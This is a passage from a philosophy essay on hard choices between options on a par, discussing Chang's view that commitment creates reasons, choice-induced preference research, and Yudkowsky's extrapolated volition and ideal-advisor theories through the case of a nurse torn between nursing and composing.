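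In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt described being wholehearted as being satisfied with one's own will, with no restless wish to change it. This stops the regress, because such satisfaction is not a further desire that needs support. But he denied that people can become wholehearted simply by deciding to. Someone may resolve to take one side, believe that the conflict is over, and then find that she is as divided as ever. Ana could announce tonight that she is a composer, and find out whether she is still divided only when someone from the ward asks her to work on Saturday.

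## Commitment as a source of reasons

Frankfurt denied that people can heal a division in themselves simply by resolving to. Chang can agree, because she claims only that a commitment could change what Ana has most reason to do, not that it would stop her from feeling divided. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) calls her view *hybrid voluntarism*. It is voluntarist because it holds that the will is a source of reasons, and hybrid because it holds that only some reasons come from the will.

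Chang starts with commitments to people. Harry wants to see a Broadway show and is $50 short. If he is the barista you chat with every morning, you may have a reason to tip him well, but hardly a reason to buy his ticket, let alone to give him a kidney. If you have committed yourself to him, you may have a reason to do both. Chang asks where these extra reasons come from. She means her answer to cover projects, such as writing a book, as well as people, so it should also cover Ana's case.

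### How the view works

A given reason, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, doesn't depend on what anyone wills. A will-based reason exists because someone has put her will behind a fact. Applied to Ana, the view has five steps:

1. Ana compares S and M by her given reasons.
2. If these favour one life, that is the life she has most reason to choose, and no act of will can reverse this.
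3. If they leave the lives on a par, she may put her will behind a feature of one of them, for instance that certain music will exist only if she writes it.
4. This feature is now a will-based reason for her to choose M.
5. Taking both kinds of reason together, she may now have most reason to choose M.

The feature in step 3 was already on Ana's list as a given reason. *Hard Choices* allows one fact to be two reasons if they have different sources. This is not quite the double counting Chang accuses Raz of, because the second reason did not exist when Ana made her comparison.

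To put your will behind something, in this sense, is to will "Let this be a reason!" Chang likens it to giving a word a meaning. If you need a word for philosophy papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful, you can stipulate that "glig" means that, and it will then mean that when you use it. But you cannot will just anything to be a reason. The fact that you are wearing red shoes cannot ordinarily count in favour of giving away a kidney, so you cannot make it a reason to do so.

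On Chang's view, people can also create reasons when their given reasons favour one option by an indeterminate amount. Suppose you are a cancer researcher close to a vaccine, and the anaesthetic for donating a kidney to Harry would dull your mind at the wrong moment. You have most reason to keep your kidney, though by an indeterminate amount. If you commit to Harry anyway, you narrow the gap without closing it. Similarly, in the model where a nursing life beats M once its service score passes about 10.5, a hospital could offer Ana a ward so good that her commitment to music would only reduce nursing's lead.

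According to step 5, Ana *may* have most reason to choose M. But options on a par stay on a par when one of them improves a little. If more time with each patient doesn't make S better than M, it is unclear why one more reason for M would make M better than S. In the same model, M beats S at every permissible weight only if the new reason adds more than one point to M's total, about twice what the extra time adds to S. Chang might say that will-based reasons come in only after the given reasons have failed to settle the choice, so even a slight one is enough. That would fit the priority of given reasons, but in the researcher's case the will-based reason offsets the given ones and so seems to be on the same scale. If it is, Ana has to will that the music counts for a good deal, not just that it counts.

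### Committing and drifting

If Ana commits to M, her commitment does not make the music she would write any better or the ward any worse. But when she is asked to work on the ward on Saturday, she has a reason to refuse that she did not have before. Her commitment does not give that reason to a friend with the same talents and the same two ideals, just as your stipulation about "glig" does not bind anyone else.

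Now suppose that she commits to S instead, by putting her will behind the fact that she can calm a frightened patient. By Chang's account she then has most reason to nurse, and she has made no mistake either. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, supports her view by noting that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street, others to teach or to take up scuba diving. She doubts that passive facts about their psychology and surroundings explain these differences. Talent and taste surely explain much of this, since someone whom finance bores has a given reason to avoid it. Ana's case is cleaner, because everything about her is the same until she commits, whether to M or to S.

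Ana might also commit to neither option. She is on next month's roster, her parents like having a nurse in the family, and she keeps going to work. *Hard Choices* calls this drifting and counts it as rational, because taking either of two options on a par does not go against one's given reasons. Chang remarks that law schools are full of drifters. If Ana drifts into nursing, she takes S intentionally but does not have most reason to take it.

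Observers may be unable to tell the committed nurse from the one who drifted, and the nurse herself may find it hard. Chang holds that people can commit without deciding to or even noticing, so someone may discover in therapy that she committed years ago. Chang's test is whether the relevant facts strike a person as giving her a special reason. This works fairly well for Harry's full bedpan, which you would leave to the nurses if you were not committed to him. It works less well for Ana, because a frightened patient should strike any decent nurse as someone to sit with, whether she committed to nursing or drifted into it.

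The discussion so far assumes that S and M are on a par. If the explanation from ignorance is right and S is the better life for Ana, then her commitment to M does not give her most reason to choose it, and she could not tell this from the evening at the piano.

### Promises, resolutions and picking

People often use "commitment" to mean a promise, and Chang thinks philosophers have modelled commitments on promises too closely. A promise needs someone to receive it, whereas a person alone in their living room can commit, in her sense, to a film star. She illustrates the difference with a stock Hollywood plot in which Jill is about to leave for the Amazon because Jack, a carefree bachelor, won't commit. Jack could sincerely promise to love and cherish her, just as he could promise to collect her dry cleaning, but the audience is waiting for him to resolve privately that she is the one. He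 makes his vow in the last scene, and it would seem empty without that resolution.

A promise to oneself is closer to what Ana does, but a person who promises herself to give up smoking and then smokes lets herself down, whereas breaking a commitment lets nobody down, not even an earlier self. Chang, following Connie Rosati, also distinguishes breaking a promise to oneself from deciding not to hold oneself to it.

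In decision theory, *resolute choice* means sticking to a plan because you adopted it, even if you would now prefer to deviate. If Ana were resolute and had turned down the better ward for music, she would later refuse to go back to the worse one, and so would avoid the loss that Broome thinks needs explaining. Commitments in *Hard Choices* need not take account of what a person has done before, and they do not bind her afterwards, so they lack the features that let resolute choice prevent this loss. You can commit to building a life with George even if he has been only a casual fling, and you can undo the commitment a moment later.

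Committing also differs from picking between identical sweets. Someone who picks a sweet has no reason to favour it over the other, either before or after she takes it. If Ana commits to M, she also has no reason beforehand that favours M overall, but her commitment gives her one.

### Grounding a reason or triggering one

Suppose that you punch someone in the nose. You then have a reason to make amends, but you did not create it in any deep sense. A principle was already in force, according to which people who punch others should make amends, and you met its condition. You *triggered* the reason. To *ground* a reason is to be what makes some fact a reason in the first place. In this terminology, promises trigger reasons, and Chang wants to show that commitments ground them. *Hard Choices* gives her argument in outline:

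1. A commitment is not a belief, desire, emotion, intention, plan or policy. It is an act of willing something to be a reason.
2. A person who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can succeed, as a person who stipulates a meaning presupposes that she can give a word a meaning.
3. It is very implausible that a principle independent of the will gives people a reason on condition that they do something which presupposes that they can create it.
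4. So if commitments change our reasons at all, they do so by grounding them.

Chang uses four requirements to argue that a commitment is none of the familiar states of mind. A commitment must be something a person can, but need not, decide to make. It must be able to begin at a moment and then last. It must sometimes be up to her, in that she may rationally make it or not. And it must explain the special reasons she has afterwards.

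Commitment can't consist of beliefs or desires, because nobody can simply decide to have them. If a demon offered you a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the most you could do is take a pill that caused the belief. Commitment can't consist of endorsing one's own desires either, because a person who commits to Harry cares about Harry, and only a narcissist would be committed to satisfying her own desires about him. People can also be committed to things they have no desire to do, as when a middle-aged man does his morning exercises with gritted teeth.

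Intentions are a better candidate, since people can decide on them and keep them, but Chang rules them out because an intention does not explain why one has a reason. The closest is what Michael Bratman calls a self-governing policy, an intention to treat certain considerations as reasons when deliberating. Chang objects that this is a kind of pretence. A clear-eyed person would not treat the considerations as reasons if they were not, and if they are reasons, the policy did not make them so.

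This leaves two gaps. First, intentions fail only one of the four requirements, that a commitment must explain new reasons. Someone who doubts that commitments create reasons will doubt this requirement before giving up the idea that Ana's commitment is an intention. Second, Chang replies to the idea of combining several states that a state which fails a requirement cannot be essential to commitment. That is right about deciding, because you cannot decide on the whole if you cannot decide on a part, but wrong about explaining, because a combination can explain what none of its parts explains.

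The claim about presupposition seems to describe correctly what a person does when she wills something to be a reason, but it does not show that she succeeds. Someone who casts a spell also presupposes that spells can work. Chang says that a person can will something to be a reason and fail.

The remaining option is a principle. Chang asks us to imagine one that gives Ana a reason she cannot create herself, on the condition that she does something that makes sense only if she can create it. An ideally rational person who understood this principle could not use it, because she would have to attempt what she knew to be impossible. It would be like a language in which a word could get its public meaning only if some individual stipulated that meaning, even though no individual can give a word its public meaning. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang extends the argument to other explanations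 of how willing could create reasons, including the norms of a practice, human interests and values, and finds them all inadequate.

A defender of given reasons can revise the principle to say that if you devote yourself to one of several worthwhile projects, you have a reason to carry it through. Many people would accept this version, which does not mention creating anything, and Ana could meet its condition by working at her music with some persistence. In reply to the similar suggestion that commitments trigger reasons through the desires and beliefs they produce, Chang argues that the connection is too loose, because an unhappy wife may be committed to a husband she despises while having none of the usual feelings. The same reply threatens the revised principle, because Chang allows that the wife might even make a policy of disregarding her husband's interests, which is hardly devotion.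 A defender can answer that it is far from obvious that such a wife has a special reason to help him. But devotion also takes time, so the revised principle gives Ana no reason on the first evening. Chang's argument has considerable force if one thinks Ana has a new reason as soon as she commits, and little otherwise.

### Deciding something into a reason

Bratman warned against "bootstrapping". If deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could justify any decision merely by making it. Chang accepts this about intentions, and gives the example of someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon. The intention gives him no reason to do it, but it does make following through *structurally* rational, in the sense that someone who doesn't do what he intends is, other things equal, at odds with himself.

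The priority of given reasons partly explains why willing could create reasons when intending cannot. A person has overwhelming reason to keep his thumb, so no commitment could give him most reason to cut it off. Ana's given reasons leave both lives open, so committing to either would not make a bad choice look like a good one. This removes the worst consequence of bootstrapping, but it does not explain how willing creates reasons. For that, Chang has only the comparison with stipulating a meaning. Stipulation is easy to understand because a word in my private vocabulary means whatever I have settled on using it to mean, but it is disputed whether something similar is true of reasons.

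Much of what is attractive in Chang's view does not depend on a power to create reasons by committing. Bratman describes a snowball effect, in which acting on an intention gives you further reasons to carry it out. Once you have put on your shoes and driven halfway to the shop, you have a reason to go on that you did not have at home. If Ana rents a studio, gives up her night shifts and finishes half a quartet, she will have plenty of given reasons to continue with M. Bratman also argues that rationality requires some stability of intention, so someone who has decided need not reopen the question every morning. Together, these two ideas can explain most of how a person's commitments shape her life after the first few weeks.

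*When Reasons Run Out* (2024) offers another way to do without will-based reasons. It addresses philosophers who hold that reasons depend on what the options are like, not on our attitudes to them, and tries to explain why it is still rational to choose what one favours when one cannot base the choice on a judgment about what one has most reason to do. If that explanation works, Ana can rationally choose music because she favours it, but she cannot add that she had most reason to. How serious a problem this is depends on how much weight one gives to the fact that people do make that further claim.

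### What guides the commitment?

If Ana's reasons don't settle the choice between M and S, she seems to have no reason to commit to M rather than to S. Anything that favours committing to M should have counted in the original comparison, and if nothing does, she might as well toss a coin.

Chang takes the second alternative but denies that it makes committing equivalent to tossing a coin. She distinguishes being *assessed* by reasons from being *guided* by them. We can assess Ana's activity of committing, because she can have given reasons to commit to one of the lives rather than toss a coin or drift, since it is good to have a say in what one has most reason to do. But once she is engaged in committing, no reason guides her to one life rather than the other. Chang thinks that asking why she willed this life and not that one misunderstands what willing is, just as it would be a mistake to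 ask for a reason to make "glig" mean one thing rather than another.

The analogy is weaker here than before. There was a reason to give "glig" its meaning, because a word for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful would be useful to someone choosing what to assign. Only the choice of that sound over another had no reason behind it. Ana's choice between two lives is much more like choosing a useful meaning than choosing a sound.

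A better reply is that she knows what is good about both lives, and she puts her will behind a merit of one of them. If someone asks why she composes, she can say that certain music will exist only if she writes it, which is true and a good reason. She cannot say why she did not put her will behind the frightened patients instead. Anyone who thinks a rational choice requires such an answer will find the commitment arbitrary, but they will also have trouble with any choice between options that are on a par or equal.

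This also means that Ana cannot learn from her commitment which life was better. If she later says that music was always the right choice for her, she is claiming more than hybrid voluntarism allows.

### What binds her?

Since a commitment is an act of will, you can end it at will. Chang considers whether this makes commitments too easy to abandon, and answers that leaving one can still have serious consequences. If you have lived with Harry for years, he has come to rely on you and you may have made promises. These give you reasons that persist after you stop willing his interests to be reasons for you. If your commitment is to Harry Houdini, who is dead, or Harry Potter, who never lived, you can end it without such consequences, and Chang thinks that is how it should be.

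At the start, Ana is more like the admirer of Houdini. Nobody depends on her and she has promised nothing. If she is tired on Friday, stops putting her will behind music, and takes the Saturday shift, she betrays no commitment, because she no longer has one. A reason she can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient may not seem like much of a reason.

If Ana takes the shift on Friday, she might have withdrawn her commitment, or she might still be committed and be acting out of tiredness or guilt, against the balance of her own reasons. A club can repeal its rules at any meeting, but members who break a rule the day before the meeting have still broken it. Ana may not know which she has done, though. If the test is whether the music still strikes her as giving her a special reason, a bad week could look just like a withdrawal. Chang has to allow for bad weeks, since she holds that people may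 be committed to what they have no desire to do.

So the fact that Ana can revoke her commitment is not a good argument that it never gave her a reason, but it does limit what she can expect from that reason. Her given reasons still leave the lives on a par, and she can commit to M this year and to S the next without making a mistake either time. A commitment therefore doesn't protect her from ending up on a worse ward than the one she turned down. If she wants protection, she can take on obligations to other people, which bind her in a way that her own will does not, for example by accepting a commission with a deadline.

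### Sartre, Taylor and Korsgaard

According to *Hard Choices*, Sartre held that the student has no reasons to go by until he chooses. Charles Taylor used the same example against this view in the 1970s, arguing that the student is torn only because his mother and his country both have a claim on him that he did not invent. If his choice created the claims, he could give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream, and he could end his actual dilemma by declaring one of the claims void.

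Taylor also objected that a person who chose all his values from scratch would have no values to choose by, and it is hard to see how such a choice would differ from just finding himself inclined one way. Taylor thought a person's identity consists partly of evaluations that he can examine and revise but cannot set aside all at once.

The point about the student does not undermine Chang's view. His mother's grief is a given reason, and he cannot will it away. Even if he commits to joining the Free French, his reason to stay is as strong as before, which explains why he may rightly feel the loss. But *Hard Choices* extends commitments to matters as small as how to wear one's hair and which toaster oven to buy, so Chang allows something close to the ice cream case. She can reply that a choice between toasters may have the structure of a hard choice and still matter very little.

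The complaint about the chooser applies to Chang in a weaker form. Ana has plenty of values, but none of them favours M when she commits. Taylor suggested that people in this position should look again at how they describe what they want, since a better description can change the want itself. Ana might realise that part of what she calls giving herself to music is a wish to be left alone, and that could change how the lives compare without any act of will. If her descriptions are already as honest as she can make them, the suggestion doesn't help her.

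Christine Korsgaard gives the will a larger role than Chang does. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that all our reasons come from the will of an agent who reflects on her desires and endorses some of them. Chang raises two well-known difficulties for such a view. The first, which Samuel Clarke pressed against Hobbes and G. A. Cohen against Korsgaard, is that if the will is the only source of reasons, nothing seems to stop a Mafioso from willing himself reasons to shoot a rival in the kneecaps. Kantians answer that a rational agent cannot will just anything, because certain requirements are built into being an agent. The second difficulty is that we can ask what reason an agent has to meet those requirements, just as we can ask what reason a torturer has to meet the requirements built into being a torturer. The answer has to appeal either to a reason that does not come from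 the will or to yet another requirement.

According to hybrid voluntarism, the Mafioso has most given reason not to shoot someone in the kneecaps, and his will cannot change that. Chang accepts that he may still have somewhat more reason to shoot than he would have had without his commitment. Many readers will find this hard to accept. A defender could restrict will-based reasons to options that are on a par, but this would remove the researcher's extra reason as well as the Mafioso's.

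*Hard Choices* also defends the view by appealing to freedom. If all reasons came from outside us, being rational would mean finding out what they require and doing it, and Kant thought this would make us slaves to them. The worry seems overstated where reasons leave several options open, as Ana's do, because she is free to nurse or to compose even if she cannot create reasons. Chang wants Ana to have a further freedom, to settle what she has most reason to do as well as what she does.

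### Does choosing change what people value?

Psychologists have studied something that looks like Chang's phenomenon since 1956, when Jack Brehm published the first *free-choice* experiment. He asked women at the University of Minnesota to rate products such as a toaster and a portable radio, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had started with similar ratings. Researchers took this as evidence that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, at having given up something good, and relieve it by thinking better of what they chose.

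M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the toaster, but ratings are imprecise and she happens to give the toaster and the radio the same score. Asked to choose, she takes the toaster. When she rates both again, the tie is unlikely to recur, and the toaster will tend to score higher. Her choice reveals a preference she had all along. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people give both sets of ratings *before* they chose. The ratings of the items they later chose and rejected still spread apart.

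Later experimenters tried to avoid this problem. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations that were supposedly flashing by too fast to see. No destinations were actually shown, so the choices could not have revealed any preference. People still gave higher ratings to the place they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice for them. In a follow-up with ordinary hypothetical choices, the group found changes that were still present two and a half to three years later. In a 2021 meta-analysis limited to designs that avoid the artefact, Hadar Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing seems to change how people rate things, though by less than the early experiments suggested.

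These findings do not show that a choice creates a reason. Brehm thought people talked themselves into being satisfied, which does not make the item they chose any better. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2014) made this clearer by asking people to choose between photographs of faces and then sometimes presenting the rejected face as their choice. Many did not notice, and later tended to prefer the face they had rejected. Since they had never committed to that face, the change in their preferences cannot have come from commitment.

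Chang's theory would not lead us to expect this change either. A commitment to music adds a reason for M and leaves the merits of S unchanged, whereas people in these experiments also think less of what they gave up. And a commitment need not change anyone's ratings at all, as the example of the unhappy wife shows. *Hard Choices* mentions neurological work by Takashi Nakao and colleagues, who found that the brain works differently when people choose by an external criterion than when they choose by something internal. This difference in how people choose would exist whether or not their choices created reasons.

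The experiments do give Ana a reason to be careful about her own testimony. If she commits to M and a year later finds the ward less appealing than she remembered, she may take this as a sign that M was the better life, or that she has truly put her will behind it. But she would probably feel much the same if she had chosen M by tossing a coin and then forgotten the toss.

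## Extrapolating one person's volition

If Ana's feelings after she chooses are poor evidence of which life was better, she might prefer to learn beforehand what she would want if she saw her situation more clearly. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay tries to define such hypothetical wants. Its proposal is about humankind, but it begins with one man, Fred.

### The diamond in box B

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his *decision*. Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

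Yudkowsky gives other ways of explaining why A is the wrong box. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would be satisfied with B. These explanations all favor the same box, but Ana's later satisfaction favors neither life. She can say that she wants "the better life for me", much as Fred wants "the box containing the diamond", but perhaps neither life is better for her than the other.

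Working out Fred's volition only requires adding one fact he doesn't know. For harder questions, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts with a detailed model of a person's mind and predicts the result of improving it. The AI might predict what she would believe if she knew more, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. He called this procedure the *dynamic*, and warned that a procedure does not extrapolate a person's volition just because its designer says it does. For example, replacing Fred with a potted plant and reading his wishes from its waving leaves would not extrapolate his volition.

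### Three improvements to Ana

If Ana *knew more*, she might learn that the hospital will close in two years, or that working alone will make her miserable by forty. Learning this could settle her choice, as learning where the diamond is settles Fred's. But if she learned only that both lives would go about as well as she already expects, that would not help her choose.

Yudkowsky's example of *thinking faster* is a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He would have found a better means to something he already wanted. Ana might similarly think of an overlooked way to arrange her working week, or realise that she has described one of her ideals badly. But it is less clear that she could work out how to weigh service against creation by thinking longer.

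Yudkowsky explains the clause *more the people we wished we were* with the example of Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but in fact he simply hates Steve. He also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

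The extrapolation can also drop Ana's craving for the sofa, since she would gladly lose it. Yudkowsky adds that a volition should include only the desires a person would want it to include, and Ana wants it to include both of her ideals. Fred's hatred conflicts with one clear picture of who he wishes to be, but Ana has two such pictures, and making her more like one does not make her more like the other.

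The order of the improvements matters. Yudkowsky wrote that you cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you would need the definition before you could start. But you can ask what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask that wiser self the same question. Ana should therefore learn and think before she says whom she wishes to be. This would help if one of her ideals rested on a mistake. If neither did, she would still have both when she had to say whom she wishes to be.

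### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures, which he called ad hoc, of how far one can rely on an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when the result is unpredictable, intractable or random, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* measures self-contradiction. Your volition is muddled if you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you did not get one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

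Suppose the AI extrapolates Ana many times, varying whatever it cannot predict, such as whom she meets. The results can show spread, muddle, or both.

| What the AI predicts | Spread | Muddle |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every Ana chooses music, and she would be content with it | Low | Low |
| Half choose nursing and half choose music, and she would be content with either | High | Low |
| Nearly every Ana chooses music, but she would regret either life | Low | High |
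| Half choose nursing and half choose music, and she would regret either life | High | High |

As described so far, Ana fits the second row, because she would approve of her life whether she became a nurse or a composer. She would be muddled if she longed for her music as a nurse and for her patients as a composer. Having two ideals is not in itself a contradiction, since she would happily live both lives if she had time.

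The table does not include parity. Suppose that every extrapolated Ana, after learning and thinking as much as possible, judges that neither life is better. That judgment is perfectly predictable, contains no contradiction and is easy to explain to the present Ana, who already agrees with it. Only her choice is uncertain. An AI that recorded her choices but ignored her judgments could not distinguish this Ana from one who was guessing.

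The proportions also do not measure how good the lives are. If each extrapolated Ana settled on one weight for service, with the weights spread evenly over the range, most of them would prefer S+ to M. An AI that followed the majority would recommend the better-staffed ward, even though Ana does not think it is better than composing.

### When the result is unclear

Yudkowsky saw that a wish to be a better person can either increase or reduce spread. Someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Ana's spread might also shrink if she wished to be braver and a braver Ana would predictably leave the ward, where she had been hiding from the risk of failure. But an unsettled choice between two kinds of person to become, like Ana's, increases spread. Yudkowsky wrote that in such a case a person's whole future may depend on "who you decide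 to be when you grow up".

He wrote that passage about individuals, but his rules for dealing with spread are about humankind. Where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. It should also require more agreement among people's extrapolated volitions to steer towards a particular future than to prevent one. If our distant descendants had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, Yudkowsky thought this might be no reason to make us eat it, but would probably be a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the results were too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

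Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky reclassified the rules about agreement and influence, including the one that makes action harder than prevention, as "auxiliary dynamics". These are features that people might want in the world the AI helps to create but that its initial procedure need not contain. He had come to think that the rules might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design. He kept the rule about leaving options open and repeated it in his answers to questions at the end of the paper, where he also insisted that an AI must never force a confident answer.

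The rule about agreement concerns agreement between people, so it cannot apply literally to Ana, but a similar rule for one person seems sensible. If nearly every extrapolated version of Ana would regret taking a management job for the salary, the AI could warn her against it without recommending nursing or music.

The idea of leaving options open applies to her more directly, but waiting is not neutral. Ana is already a nurse, and each year she waits is another year on the ward. Unless someone protects her chance to compose, an AI that waits for her decision may help her drift into S.

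Yudkowsky thought an AI should set a few background rules for the world rather than choose people's careers or optimise other details of their lives, though he counted this among the auxiliary features too. The AI would also have to predict people without creating conscious simulations of them, which might make it less accurate about individuals even if it could predict a whole population well. He was even more cautious about people extrapolating their friends' volitions, because we do it badly and are too eager to interfere for other people's good. If Ana has heard a friend's argument that she really wants music and still disagrees, her answer settles the matter between them.

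### Yudkowsky's later version

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the reference site Arbital that Yudkowsky and others wrote and last updated in 2023, changes the third clause. It replaces being more the people we wished we were with knowing ourselves perfectly and having more self-control or more ability to change ourselves. It adds that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. The answer is easy in the case of the sofa. But if Ana had perfect self-control, she could make herself practise every evening or take every extra shift, and she would still have to decide which.

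The article also describes the proposal as far too difficult for the first advanced AI. It explains what the AI should do when people's extrapolated wishes differ. If they all want to survive but want different pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

A single person can also have circular preferences about pizza, such as preferring onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests helping by offering all three at once, working out which the person would enjoy most, or predicting what they would ask for once they understood that their preferences were circular. If that request depended on how the problem was explained, one could instead, for example, let them choose and make sure that the pizza is not poisoned.

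Ana's preferences are incomplete, not circular, but this last piece of advice fits her case well. If her request depended on whether Broome or Chang had explained hard cases to her, the AI would have no good reason to act on it. The AI could still check both lives for hidden disasters and let her choose.

In a comment on the online essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky noted that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and that this should not count as a reason to give him any. He wanted an extrapolation to model how his *present* values would judge future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied. This would keep the nurse and the composer from simply favoring their own lives, but Ana's present values don't rank the two lives.

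For a person with several possible volitions, he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which delegates for different views bargain in an imaginary parliament. Ana's ideals could each send delegates, who would probably reach some agreement. But the agreement would depend on how many seats each ideal had, and choosing those numbers is close to deciding how much service should weigh against creation.

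### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had similar ideas before Yudkowsky. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. People call these *ideal advisor* theories because the improved self wants things *for* the actual one. An ideal Ana who already understood harmony perfectly would not need lessons, but she might well want the actual Ana to take some.

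Railton and Smith were also explaining what a person's good or reasons consist in, whereas Yudkowsky, in his 2004 essay, wanted a question that a machine could at least approximately answer. He described his procedure as a starting point that people might later replace. But in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, extrapolated volition is an account of what "right" means, with Railton's theory among its closest antecedents.

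### Why idealise?

In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) asked why an improved self's wants should have authority over the actual person. It makes sense to repair a watch because there is a fact about what time it is, and a working watch is more likely to match it. If the time were simply whatever your watch showed, you would lose this reason to repair it. Likewise, it makes sense to improve Ana's judgment if one life is already better for her. But Railton and others hold that a person's wants *make* things good for her. Enoch argued that these philosophers have no good reason to prefer improved wants to actual ones, except that actual wants so often give the wrong answer. He thought it ad hoc to adjust the theory for that reason alone.

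Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that we give a person better information so that she knows what she is choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between them. The tester need not know or assume which flavour should win. He only wants her to respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option at all. Sobel also argued that wants other than our actual ones need not seem alien to us, since nobody feels threatened by asking local people which restaurants are good. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

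Sobel's reply is a good defence of "knew more". Fred wants the diamond, and telling him where it is helps him want the right box. The reply is a much weaker defence of making Ana more the person she wishes she were, because this may change what she looks for in a life without giving her a more accurate picture of nursing or composing. Sobel himself held that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot offer an accurate forecast. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has similarly argued that both sides overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be.

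A person's own wishes about who to become could supply the missing justification. Fred, as he is now, hopes to be rid of his hatred, so an AI that discounts it is following one of his actual wants. This is a good answer to Enoch for people whose wishes about themselves agree. But Ana wishes to become two different people, so her wishes would justify two different extrapolations.

Arbital offers another answer, based on counting. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes you see seven does not add an apple. Likewise, a pill that changes what you think is right does not change what is right. On this theory, your present mind determines a question about what is right, and you answer it imperfectly, as you might a long sum. An AI could therefore track a fact that your mind fixes but you have not worked out. Enoch conceded that theories which openly revise our ordinary idea of value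 can better justify idealising, and this may well be one of them.

The comparison assumes that Ana's present mind fixes an answer, just as there are six apples on the table before anyone counts them. If her values did not determine a weight for service more exact than somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, however long she thought about them, a more powerful AI could not find a more exact one.

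## One endpoint or several

Many people will still expect Ana's values to determine an answer, and expect her to reach it if she learns and thinks enough. Their reasoning might run as follows:

1. Ana is torn between S and M only because she lacks information or has thought too hastily.
2. Extrapolation gives her the information and the time to think.
3. So the extrapolated Ana would no longer be torn, and would settle on one life.
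4. The life she would settle on is the better life for her.

Line 1 adds haste to the explanation from ignorance, and anyone who believes that S and M are on a par will reject it. Line 3 is also weak, because even if every extrapolated Ana would settle on a life, they might not all settle on the same one. Similarly, every child in a class can have a favourite colour without any colour being everyone's favourite. Line 4 follows only if they all agree, because S and M cannot each be better than the other.

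### An ideal based on a mistake

The argument works well in some cases. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) starts with three in which information plainly improves a desire. A thirsty man no longer wants the drink in front of him when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged no longer does after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard is less keen once he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Each already wanted something else, such as a safe drink, and learns that they were going about getting it the wrong way.

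We can change Ana's story to resemble these. Suppose she wants to give herself to the sick so that she can be like her grandmother, who gave up a singing career to nurse and, according to the family, never regretted it. The grandmother's letters, which Ana has not read, show that she regretted it bitterly and hoped nobody would follow her example. An AI predicts that Ana would lose this ideal on reading the letters, whatever else she had read or done beforehand, and that she would give the letters as her reason. Extrapolation would then leave her with one ideal, and the present Ana would probably agree as soon as she saw the evidence.

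More time to think can have the same effect. If Ana had never asked herself what giving herself to the sick requires, she might realize after a week's thought that volunteering on Sundays would completely satisfy the wish, and M would then have no rival.

In the original story, Ana could read the same letters, feel sorry for her grandmother and still want to nurse, because she cares about the patients for their own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that idealisation owes some of its appeal to confusing these two situations. His *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) distinguishes correcting someone's mistakes about how to get what she wants, which is fairly simple in theory, from working out what a person with conflicting ends should want. He adds that if facts about the world cannot settle what we should want for its own sake, then knowing all of them will not settle it either.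 Someone who thinks one life is better for Ana whatever she wants will reject that premise, but the defenders of extrapolation whom Carlsmith addresses generally accept it.

### Can one person know both lives?

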